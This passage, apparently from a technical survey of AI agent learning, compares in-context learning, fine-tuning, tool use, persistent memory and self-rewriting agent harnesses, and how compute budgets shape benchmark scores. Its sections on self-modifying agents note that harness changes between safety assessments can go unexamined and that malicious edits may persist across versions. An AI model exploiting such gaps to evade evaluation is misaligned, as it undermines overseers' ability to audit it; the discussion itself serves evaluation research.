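$I(Q;Z)$ is the information that the memory $Z$ (the context or the new weights) stores about the query $Q$. $K$ is the benefit of correcting the model's default expectations, such as what form an answer should take. $D$ is the loss from using the memory's contents poorly.

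One experiment compared learning from context with fine-tuning on a transformer with 104,194 weights, built to learn small regression problems from examples in its context. When all the examples fitted in the window, the context saved 2.7 to 7.0 bits more per query than fine-tuning, and every fine-tuning schedule tested made the predictions worse. When the window held only 16 examples, further examples did not improve the predictions made from context. Fine-tuning kept improving, overtook the context at 256 examples and was saving 10.7 bits by 1,024. An agent debugging one program is usually in the first situation, because its few, highly relevant observations fit in the window.

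Neither fine-tuning nor learning from context is better in general. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large models the same information through fine-tuning and in context, and found that the models could generalise more flexibly from the context. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning was better for learning an artificial language when the test strings came from that language. Different models reached similar proficiency after fine-tuning but varied widely when learning from context, so two models can gain very different amounts from the same observations in context.

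Whether training on information takes less computation than rereading it depends mainly on how often the information is needed. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so ten training passes through a 50,000-token manual take about as much as reading it 30 times. A company whose agents consult the manual thousands of times a day could save computation by training on it, if the model learned it reliably. The saving is smaller if the system stores and reuses the computation for repeated text.

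A context update is easy to reverse only if the harness handles the deletion correctly. Chlon and Huang note that the model's stored computation for later text depends on the earlier text, so the software has to recompute everything after the deleted part. A summary written during compaction may also preserve the deleted information, and deleting text does not restore a file that the agent changed. Restoring an old copy of the weights removes everything else the model has learned since then, and there is usually no simple way to remove a single lesson.

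### What a fixed model can reach

The loop can supply facts that the weights lack, but it is less clear whether it can supply new skills. One view is that context can only bring out behaviour that the weights already allow.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) makes this view precise. A network trained on many tasks tends towards an ideal predictor that estimates which of those tasks it is facing and updates the estimate as it reads. A context can steer such a predictor to a single task if training gave that task some probability. The context may fail to do so if the target is a mixture of tasks or a task that needs substantially new behaviour.

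The researchers illustrate this with networks trained to predict coin flips, where each coin's chance of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the ideal prediction for the next flip is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Suppose the new task is a coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. A prefix of eight flips with one head moves the prediction to 2/10, and a longer prefix with about 20 per cent heads keeps it close to that value.

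Now suppose the coin has either a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads, and each is equally likely. After four heads and one tail, the correct prediction is 79 per cent, because the coin is almost certainly the 80 per cent one. The original rule gives 5/7, or 71 per cent, and adding a balanced prefix of one head and one tail lowers this to 67 per cent. Changing the weights can solve the problem, but no prefix of flips can, because the network's estimate of the bias always has one peak and the correct estimate has two.

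Coin flips are very different from software engineering. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what counts as substantially new for a frontier model, whose training data is vast and only partly known. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) states the condition informally, requiring that the new task be "not too different" from those in pretraining. That principle is reasonable, but it gives little help in predicting which tasks a particular agent will fail.

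### Outside programs do part of the work

The theory above concerns the model's own predictions, but an agent also has an interpreter, a file system and other programs it can run. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves that a model with tools can reach solutions that the same weights would almost never produce as text.

Their proof uses a function $H$ whose output looks random, such as an idealised version of the hash functions used in cryptography. If the output has $m$ bits, a model without tools can only guess it, with a $2^{-m}$ chance of success. A model with an interpreter can call the function and copy the answer. For any solution $y$ that depends on this value,

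$$q(y)=p(y)\cdot 2^{-m},$$

where $p$ is the probability with the tool and $q$ the probability without it. At 256 bits, $q$ is practically zero.

A second argument is that a model may be able to describe an algorithm correctly but unable to carry it out in text, because the steps would take too many tokens. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Working through the same checks in words would take at least ten million tokens, more than a typical context window holds.

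Lin and Xu also claim that adding a tool loses nothing, since a model can always decline to use it. This part of their proof is weaker, because it shows that every text-only solution keeps some probability, but not that the probability stays high enough to matter. They tested Qwen3-8B on 512 hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. The version with a Python interpreter solved 15.4 per cent of problems that the text-only version failed, and failed 1.8 per cent that the text-only version solved. The tool-using version had also undergone reinforcement learning with the interpreter, so the experiment doesn't isolate what a tool adds to fixed weights.

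The interpreter helped with more than arithmetic. The tool-using model still led by about 9 per cent on the problems that depended most on abstract insight, partly because it could test conjectures numerically before trying to prove them. But the benefit depends on the subject, and *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found little improvement in geometry.

The claim that weights limit behaviour is true of the model but can mislead when applied to the agent. The weights need to make it reasonably likely that the model will write the right tool call and interpret the result, but they don't need to contain the answer or even a practical way of calculating it in words.

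### Training a model to use the loop

Training can raise that probability. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more or less likely according to a reward, to teach two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models to repair programs from execution feedback. The models worked on competitive programming problems from a collection called CodeContests.

In each training run, the model wrote a program and the harness ran it on the problem's public tests. If any failed, the model received the results and tried again, up to three programs in total. Hidden private tests then helped decide the reward, so the model couldn't succeed by copying expected outputs from the feedback. The reward was 1 if the final program passed every test and −1 if it failed any, with a further penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code. To keep the model from drifting too far,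 the researchers subtracted

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t)}{\rho(a_t\mid c_t)},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the restraint. They made 12,000 updates to the model with 8 billion weights and 8,000 to the one with 70 billion.

The next table gives the percentage of test problems solved. Both methods allowed three programs per problem.

| Method | 8B, before training | 8B, after | 70B, before training | 70B, after |
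|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent programs | 11.8 | 9.7 | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| Up to three programs with feedback | 10.5 | 16.0 | 27.4 | 40.1 |

For the larger model, the loop alone added 1.2 points and training alone added 4.1. Together they added 13.9, which is 8.6 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra 8.6 points cannot be attributed to either the loop or training alone. The smaller model became better at repair but worse at writing independent programs, so a weight update can affect tasks other than the intended one.

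Before training, the models often returned the same program despite an error message, much like the small models in Gumaan's experiments. After training, they made larger changes. To check whether the trained models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with results from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. Repairs then succeeded less often, so the content of the feedback mattered.

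Since Llama 3.1, developers have extended this kind of training to whole software projects. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning inside an agent harness, with rewards from compilation errors and test results. Each batch contained 1,024 runs, with 64 attempts at each of 16 problems. *SWE-Master* (2026) combines training on a teacher model's trajectories with reinforcement learning from real execution. The resulting agent reached 70.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with extra computation at test time. Other developers use imitation alone, and *One to More, More to One* (2026) lists both approaches among current methods for software agents.

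Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they could already do. If it only improves reliability, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts. Gehring and colleagues' results give some support to this view. Training raised the 70B model's score by 12.6 points when it wrote up to three programs, but by 4.2 points when it wrote 100 and could submit ten.

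Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. On tasks that required combining several tool calls, the RL-trained agent's lead grew with more attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on matched data instead reduced the range of problems the agent could solve. Zhai and Shao conclude that RL expanded this range because the agent explored during training, not because it saw more data.

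*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found an expansion, but the advantage from training could shrink or reverse when the agent had few interactions. Training mostly helped the agent keep long runs going and recover from errors, rather than consistently improving its individual actions. A test with a tight step limit could therefore miss most of the improvement.

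Training can replace some of the feedback from running code. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) recorded what programs did when they ran, turned the records into written explanations and trained models to predict the output of code. The main model, CWM, used its predictions to check and repair its own programs. On 282 CodeContests problems, it solved 63.2 per cent on average per run, compared with 65.3 per cent using real execution and 60.8 per cent for a version trained to solve problems without this loop. The repair loop used more computation than a single answer, so the training does not account for the whole gain over the version without the loop.

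Without the special training, the simulated loop lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 44.7 to 34.1 per cent and the official version of CWM's from 49.0 to 44.2. Maimon and colleagues found that models without this training predicted outputs poorly and did not use the feedback. Even a well-trained simulator struggles with operations such as multiplying large numbers. It also cannot determine which files are on a particular computer, so facts of that kind still require real execution.

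### How trajectories become training data

A successful run leaves a record of every context and action. A developer can collect many of these trajectories, discard the failures and train the model to reproduce the actions in the rest. The usual loss for one trajectory is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t).$$

Lowering the training loss makes each recorded action more probable in the context where it occurred. The loss normally leaves out the observations, because the environment produces those. In *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models*, Tao, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe the wider process as a cycle in which a model attempts tasks, filters the results, updates and is evaluated. They say the update can be "in-weight or in-context", so the same experience can be used for either kind of learning.

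The verifier again determines much of the result when the weights are retrained. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which a small model learned from a larger model's solutions to programming puzzles. The small model's score rose from 7.5 to 21.5 per cent with unchecked solutions, and to 38.2 per cent when a Python interpreter had removed the wrong ones. On hard tasks, even a fairly strict verifier can accept more wrong answers than right ones, and training on the accepted trajectories will then make those mistakes more likely.

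Successful runs don't guarantee an improvement either. When Gehring and colleagues fine-tuned the 70B model on its own successful runs, its score went from 27.5 to 27.2 per cent. Putting successful examples in the context lowered it to 20.3. The model could already produce these successful runs. Reinforcement learning also used the failures, and kept generating new attempts as the model changed.

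Lampinen and Chaudhry suggest another way to move information from context to weights. They had a model draw inferences from material in its context and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which made the fine-tuned model generalise better.

### Updating weights during use

The distinction between the loop and retraining is less clear when a system trains on what it observes while doing a task. The weights then need a time index too:

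$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t;o_t).$$

A model's weights can also be updated during use. Information then arrives automatically, as it does in the loop, but part of it ends up in the weights. Chlon and Huang updated the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after each unit of text. Given four Shakespeare passages that fit in its context window, the updated model predicted further passages better than the original model did with the same text in its context, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The context contained all the information, so the result shows that GPT-2 made poor use of it. A current model would probably use its context better, and the experiment did not involve an agent with tools.

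A practical way to classify such a system is to delete the context and check whether the model keeps the learned behaviour. If it does, the system has retrained itself, however small the update. An evaluator then needs to know whether the weights are reset before each task. If they aren't, the model changes during the test, and the order of the tasks can affect the score.

Prompt tuning is a borderline case because it uses gradients but leaves the weights fixed. The gradients adjust a short series of numerical vectors at the start of the context. In the coin experiments by Genewein and colleagues, six such vectors worked better than any ordinary prefix of six flips, but they still couldn't adapt the network optimally to a mixture of two coins. Agents can also preserve information without changing the weights by keeping notes, building libraries of skills or editing their own harness.

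### Compute-equivalent gain

Since a better harness and a better-trained model can both raise a score, it would be useful to measure them in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues propose the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that training a model took an amount of computation $C$, and that adding a tool or a harness raises its score. Let $C'$ be the computation needed to train a plain model that reaches the higher score without the addition. The compute-equivalent gain is

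$$\mathrm{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}.$$

One of their examples is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a harness that explores several possible next steps, tests the resulting code and continues from the most promising ones. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with a basic prompt containing a few examples. OpenAI had not published the training computation for either model, but common estimates were about $2\times10^{24}$ operations for GPT-3.5 and $2\times10^{25}$ for GPT-4. A plain model would have needed at least as much training computation as GPT-4 to match GPT-3.5 with LATS, so by these estimates, adding LATS was equivalent to increasing GPT-3.5's training computation more than tenfold.

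The LATS harness generated five candidates at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each candidate, so each problem took up to $5\times8\times2=80$ times the inference compute of a single answer. The CEG leaves out this extra compute, so Davidson and colleagues report it separately.

Their other estimate for LATS shows how sensitive the measure can be to its inputs. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training computation. LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct. If every 15 points requires ten times as much computation, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training computation by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400. If the gap between the two models had been 20 points, the multiple would have been about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain, since it rests on a line through two data points.

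Most of the methods surveyed produced gains above 5, and some produced gains above 20, while any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The survey's results come from other researchers' papers, which may have favoured benchmarks where the new method looked good. When the survey recalculated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller.

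The old figures should not be used as multipliers for the agents of 2026. Developers now train models to reason and use tools before release, so part of what counted as an addition in 2023 is already in the weights. An elaborate harness may add less to such a model, while a simple loop may add more, as it did after Gehring and colleagues' training. Evaluators also no longer have an obvious plain model for comparison.

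The measure is undefined for many agent tasks. A model that can only produce text cannot install software on a server, however much computation goes into training it, so $C'$ does not exist. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs on such tasks instead. Their individual numbers have held up less well than their broader finding that a cheap change made after training can matter as much as a several-fold increase in training computation. This finding is a problem for any rule that relies on training computation to identify dangerous models.

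## Can gains last beyond one task without new weights?

An agent that spends an hour working out how to build a software project loses that knowledge when its context disappears, unless the harness has saved it. If the harness has saved it, the agent on run $t$ is $A_t=(\theta,\Sigma_t)$, where the weights $\theta$ stay fixed and the harness and its files, $\Sigma_t$, change between runs.

Developers use four main kinds of storage, and many systems combine them.

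| Storage | Contents | When the agent uses it | How errors come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Facts, rules of thumb and lessons, in words | When the harness adds them to the context | The agent or a person corrects the text |
| Past attempts | Records of earlier runs, often only successful ones | When a new task resembles an old one | A verifier filters runs before storage |
| Code library | Programs with names, descriptions and inputs | When the model calls one | Programs that fail or go unused are deleted |
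| Harness changes | New tools, prompts or control logic | At every step | The developer tests new versions and keeps old ones |

Agents often notice that a program is faulty when they call it, but a wrong note about which library version a project needs can go uncorrected for months if no later run checks it.

### Notes and past attempts

The reflections in Reflexion were notes of this kind, but the agent used them only in further trials at the same task. The same limit applies to a result in *Battery-Sim-Agent* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), whose agent adjusts the parameters of a simulated battery, such as electrode thickness, until the simulation's voltage and capacity curves match those of a target battery. The agent's memory starts with rules from human experts. During a warm-up, the agent tries changes and records their effects. After each later round, the harness adds the latest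 change, the reason for it and the result.

The researchers then removed parts of this set-up one at a time, using the open model Qwen2.5-32B with 15 rounds per case. The average error was 3.33 per cent with the full set-up, 5.44 per cent without expert knowledge, and 32.94 per cent without memory between rounds. The last figure is slightly worse than the 30.08 per cent a model with 7 billion weights reached with the full set-up.

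These averages come from eight cases with one battery chemistry, so a few very bad runs could account for much of the difference. The experiment shows that the agent needed a record of its own earlier steps, but not that lessons from one battery help with the next.

Evidence on whether gains carry over between tasks comes from web agents. *SCAFFOLD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared many systems using the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with five rounds of practice for those that learn. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, and on live websites from three subject areas absent from practice.

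| What the agent stored | WebArena | Unfamiliar sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (AgentOccam, the best such agent) | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Past runs, shown as examples (Synapse) | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Long-term notes (Mem0) | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| Routines described in words (Agent Workflow Memory) | 24.3 | 23.6 |
| Code library (SkillWeaver) | 29.1 | 25.8 |
| Code library (SCAFFOLD, weights frozen) | 34.7 | 34.0 |

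Code did best, but the harnesses differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storage type. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the routines and code in the bottom three rows, so some of their lead may come from knowledge in GPT-4o's weights rather than from the small model's experience.

### Libraries of reusable code

The approach goes back to Voyager (2023), an agent that built a library of its own programs for playing Minecraft. Such libraries tend to fill with near-duplicates, and much of SCAFFOLD's design deals with that problem.

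SCAFFOLD starts with an empty library. In each round the agent attempts tasks, a verifier picks out the successful runs, and software groups those with similar instructions. GPT-4o turns each group into a program, called a skill, whose inputs are whatever varied between the runs. Skills can call other skills. On a shopping site, clicking on a piece of text became a skill in the first round, searching and filtering in the second, and buying the cheapest item in a category in the third.

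A new skill must be based on at least two successful runs and must work on a further example. The harness checks one condition before running a skill and another afterwards. If the result is wrong, the harness retries once and then returns control to the model. The system removes a skill from the library if it succeeds in fewer than 60 per cent of its last 20 uses, and writes a replacement from new runs.

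Every second round, the system also looks for a library $\mathcal L$ that makes this total smaller:

$$F(\mathcal L)=\sum_{\sigma\in\mathcal L}|\sigma|+\sum_{\zeta}|\zeta|_{\mathcal L}.$$

Here $|\sigma|$ is the length of a skill, and $|\zeta|_{\mathcal L}$ is the length of a past successful run $\zeta$ when rewritten as briefly as the library allows. A login routine that occurs in 40 runs is worth storing because it shortens all of them, while storing a routine that occurs once usually adds more length than it removes. After five rounds the library had about 180 skills, compared with about 470 without this step.

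The full version of SCAFFOLD also fine-tunes the model on its successful runs after each round, which raised its WebArena score from 34.7 per cent with the library alone to 42.7 per cent. Fine-tuning without a library reached 30.4 per cent.

One call to a skill can perform many clicks, so SCAFFOLD could take more actions than its rivals under the same limit. He and colleagues therefore ran a check on the fine-tuned version in which every click and keystroke inside a skill counted towards the limit.

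| Maximum basic actions | SkillWeaver | SkillRL | SCAFFOLD with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 26.4 | 36.9 |
| 30 | 29.1 | 31.6 | 42.7 |

The lead holds at every limit, so extra actions don't explain it. The paper says the margin is widest at the tightest limit, but this is true only of the ratio. The lead over SkillRL, which also trains its model, grows from 6.6 to 11.1 percentage points as the limit loosens.

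### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A coding agent's harness is itself a program, so the agent can edit it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system (DGM) that does this repeatedly with the weights frozen. It starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of agents. The choice is random but favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
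2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks, starting with ten and moving on to more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 repetitions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a separate search raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the original editing tool could only show or replace whole files, while a later version could work on individual lines. Other changes had the agent make several attempts at a task and a model choose between them,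 so part of the gain came from using more inference compute.

Keeping weak agents in the archive helped, because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that a faulty or malicious edit can persist in all the versions descended from it.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system in which an agent improves itself without scoring new versions on tasks. The agent reads its own code, proposes seven improvements and implements each in a separate copy. It then compares the copies and writes one new version that combines the compatible changes. Simple automatic tests reject any version that doesn't run properly. With those tests, the average score on three benchmarks rose from 62.7 to 76.1 per cent. Without them, it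 fell to 52.0 per cent, so an agent that rewrites itself without such tests can end up worse than it began.

Orchestration can also change within a single run. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, O'Connor (2026) removes the fixed loop and has the harness run whatever program the model writes. That program calls tools, decides which results to keep, builds the next context and calls the model again. The model then writes another program, which can follow a different plan. O'Connor designed a language for this, SPELL, in which a program can edit its own text without repeating actions it has already taken.

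Models that had never been trained on SPELL could use it from instructions in the context. With GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort, the SPELL agent solved 171 of 300 tasks on SWE-bench Lite, while OpenAI's Codex solved 172. The SPELL agent used 51 million tokens, compared with Codex's 156 million, mainly because it dropped old tool results. At high effort, Codex solved 185 tasks and the SPELL agent again solved 171. The SPELL agent did much worse than Codex on AppWorld, a test of using everyday apps, where it completed 42.1 per cent of tasks and Codex completed 63.2 per cent.

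These experiments measure performance within a task, so they are not evidence of lasting gains. SPELL lets the user choose the opening program, so a developer could save a good program and start the next run from it. Without guidance, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote an ordinary agent loop with some context pruning.

### Do the gains carry over?

An agent's gains on the tasks that shaped its files may not carry over to other tasks. The next table compares gains on those tasks with gains on other benchmarks, in percentage points. It includes the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), a variant of DGM that favours parents whose descendants do well. HGM edits an agent after studying one failed run. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), which builds on HGM, can also compare runs on different tasks, or runs by different agents on the same task.

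| System | Tasks that guided the changes | Gain there | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, original, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | +30.0 | Polyglot +14.7 |
| DGM, original, o3-mini | Polyglot | +24.0 | SWE-bench Verified +4.5 |
| DGM, 2026 rerun, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | +26.7 | Verified −0.7, Polyglot −1.3 |
| DGM, 2026 rerun, Qwen-3.7-Plus | SWE-bench Pro | +16.7 | Verified +6.0, Polyglot 0.0 |
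| HGM, Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot | +27.1 | Pro −3.4, Multilingual +1.6 |
| MGM, Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot | +42.4 | Pro +10.0, Multilingual +13.3 |
| ELITE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None | n/a | Pro +25.6, Verified +9.3, Polyglot +5.3 |

Zhang and colleagues took their results as a sign of general skill. The rerun by Ren and colleagues casts doubt on that, since DGM gained nothing in three of four transfer tests. One possible reason is that the 2025 agent started with such crude tools that almost any repair helped everywhere, while the agent in the rerun already solved about 60 per cent of the tasks with DeepSeek. That can't fully explain the difference, because ELITE started with that same agent and found changes that helped on all three benchmarks.

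Choosing versions by their score on a small, fixed set of tasks seems to be part of the problem. One variant of ELITE kept the best-scoring of the seven copies, using tasks from SWE-bench Pro to choose. Its score rose from 85.6 to 91.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro but fell from 69.3 to 62.0 per cent on Polyglot. That variant had only one run, though. MGM also used task scores and its gains carried over, so how a system uses the scores may matter more than whether it uses them.

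Gains carry over to other models more readily. DGM's best agent for SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent and o3-mini's from 23.0 to 33.0. Liu and colleagues took harnesses evolved with a Qwen model and used them with two DeepSeek models, whose scores rose by 10 and 25 points with HGM and by 17 and 30 with MGM. But they tested these models on the same 60 tasks that had guided the changes. A harness tuned to those tasks could help any model solve them, so their results are evidence of transfer between models but not between tasks.

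How a stored skill identifies the parts of a web page also affects how well it transfers to other websites. SkillWeaver's programs identify a button by its internal label on a particular site, while SCAFFOLD's describe it in words and have a small model find it on the page. When He and colleagues trained each system on one website and tested it on another, SkillWeaver completed 16.6 per cent of tasks on average, and SCAFFOLD, with fine-tuning, completed 35.9 per cent. In most of these comparisons, researchers tested their own method against others, often with one to three runs per system, so the size of each lead is less certain than the general pattern.

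### What a test of a fresh copy can miss

Suppose a company starts two copies of an agent with identical weights and erases one copy's files every night. The other keeps its files and works on the same software for six weeks, collecting notes on how to build it, writing scripts for common repairs and improving its own editing tool. The two copies could then differ considerably in ability. In the DGM experiment, changes to the harness alone raised the score from 20 to 50 per cent. The copy that kept its files could also be worse, if its notes are out of date or it has damaged its own tools.

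Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examine what frozen weights can guarantee. Let $V_0$ be the agent's initial quality, $B$ the highest quality it can reach and $\eta_t$ its gain in round $t$. If every round brings a gain, then

$$\sum_t \eta_t\le B-V_0,$$

so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The paper assumes that fixed weights impose such a ceiling, but that a rewritten harness can still bring new solutions within reach on the way there. The inequality gives no value for $B$, which could be far above the score of a fresh copy. The paper also points out that safety frameworks mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a harness that changes between assessments may go unexamined.

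Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but do not run, an experiment to test this argument. It would hold the model fixed and compare four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them. If the share of tasks solved within many attempts stayed the same across all four, checking the model alone would miss nothing on those harnesses.

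The results for MGM, ELITE and SCAFFOLD's frozen version count against the usual objection that gains from stored files are generally too narrow to matter, although the DGM rerun supports it for methods that tune a harness to one benchmark. Narrow gains can also matter in practice. An agent that spends six weeks on one company's software will mostly face tasks like those it has already done, so a fresh copy without its stored files is a poor guide to its performance there, even if what it learned is useless elsewhere. The objection is stronger when the question is whether the agent can now do something quite unrelated to its work.

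An evaluator can measure the difference directly by saving the working copy's files and running the same new tasks with and without them:

$$\Delta=s(\theta,\Sigma_t)-s(\theta,\Sigma_0),$$

where $s$ is the success rate, $\Sigma_t$ the current harness with its files and $\Sigma_0$ the original. The tasks have to be new, because the files may contain answers to old ones. Running tasks from the agent's usual work separately from unrelated tasks would also show how narrow the gain is.

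## How much does a score depend on the compute allowed?

The success rate $s$ also depends on how much compute the agent may use before the evaluator stops it. A run that reaches the limit without an answer usually counts as a failure, and the score alone doesn't show whether the agent was stuck or close to finishing.

Published results often don't state the compute limit. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked 61 sources of benchmark scores, such as leaderboards and developers' own reports. They found no stated token budget in 42 of them. Their main experiment measured how much the budget affects scores.

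### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

The experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, using the same simple ReAct-style harness for all six. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The researchers added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, one with ten models and one with five, which brought the total to twelve models.

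| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Completes jobs on a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many subjects, without tools | 100 | 5 million |
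| HealthBench (hard questions) | Answers medical questions, without tools | 100 | 10 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Breaks into a system to find a hidden string | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The harness compacted the context whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The run ended if a separate model classified three or more consecutive submissions as equivalent.

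Each model attempted every task in the five main benchmarks five times under each of two conditions. Without feedback, the agent learned only that the harness had saved its answer. With oracle feedback, it learned whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended once an answer was fully correct. The cybersecurity tests used only oracle feedback.

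To show how performance grows with spending, McFadyen and colleagues draw a cumulative curve. Let $s_i$ be the score of run $i$, which on most of the benchmarks is 1 if any of its submissions was correct and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The height of the curve at $t$ tokens is

$$S(t)=\frac1N\sum_i s_i\,\mathbf 1(\kappa_i\le t),$$

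where $N$ is the number of runs and $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose three runs out of five solve a task, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens. The curve stands at 20 per cent at 1 million tokens, 40 per cent at 5 million and 60 per cent at 10 million. An evaluator who stopped every run at 1 million would report 20 per cent.

The curve never falls, because a wrong answer late in a run doesn't cancel an earlier correct one. The score it shows at 1 million tokens may differ from the score in a test with a limit of 1 million, since an agent that knows it has fewer tokens can plan differently. For this reason, *metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the research non-profit METR, recommends telling agents their budget.

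The researchers also check whether the curve is still rising when the budget runs out. If $y$ is its height in percentage points, the growth rate at the limit is

$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

They treat the curve as having plateaued if $g_{\text{cap}}$ is below 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since $\log_{10}2$ is about 0.3, the last doubling of the budget must then have added less than 0.3 points. The threshold is a convention, and a curve that is flat over one doubling could rise again with a larger budget.

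### How much the larger budgets added

The next table compares the score at the study's limit with the score at the upper end of the budgets other evaluators typically use. Because the budget increases varied widely, the last column shows the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's limit | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
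| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench rose little, mainly because its budget grew little, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores had nearly stopped rising, but only once the budget was already large. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Software agents evidently need a lot of compute, and the leaderboards with larger budgets already allow most of what helps. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model plateaued within 16,000 tokens, and more than 600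 times that budget made almost no difference.

The two large gains are uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report them as 11.7 ± 11.0 for FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath sample has only twelve tasks, so each task changes the score by 8.3 points, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training. All the results also come from one harness, and a curve that is flat with that harness might rise with different tools.

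Scores can stop rising with more compute at either a low or a high level. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have stopped improving because it could not complete the remaining steps, while Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

### Feedback during the run

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24 per cent of first submissions were correct under both conditions. Further submissions then added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it. Without feedback, 98 per cent of runs ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. An agent that knew its answer was wrong had a reason to keep looking, and scores continued to improve for about 13 submissions. The successful runs used slightly more submissions with feedback than without, so its main effect was to prolong the search. (The researchers had removed the multiple-choice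 questions to prevent guessing.)

The effect was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where further submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

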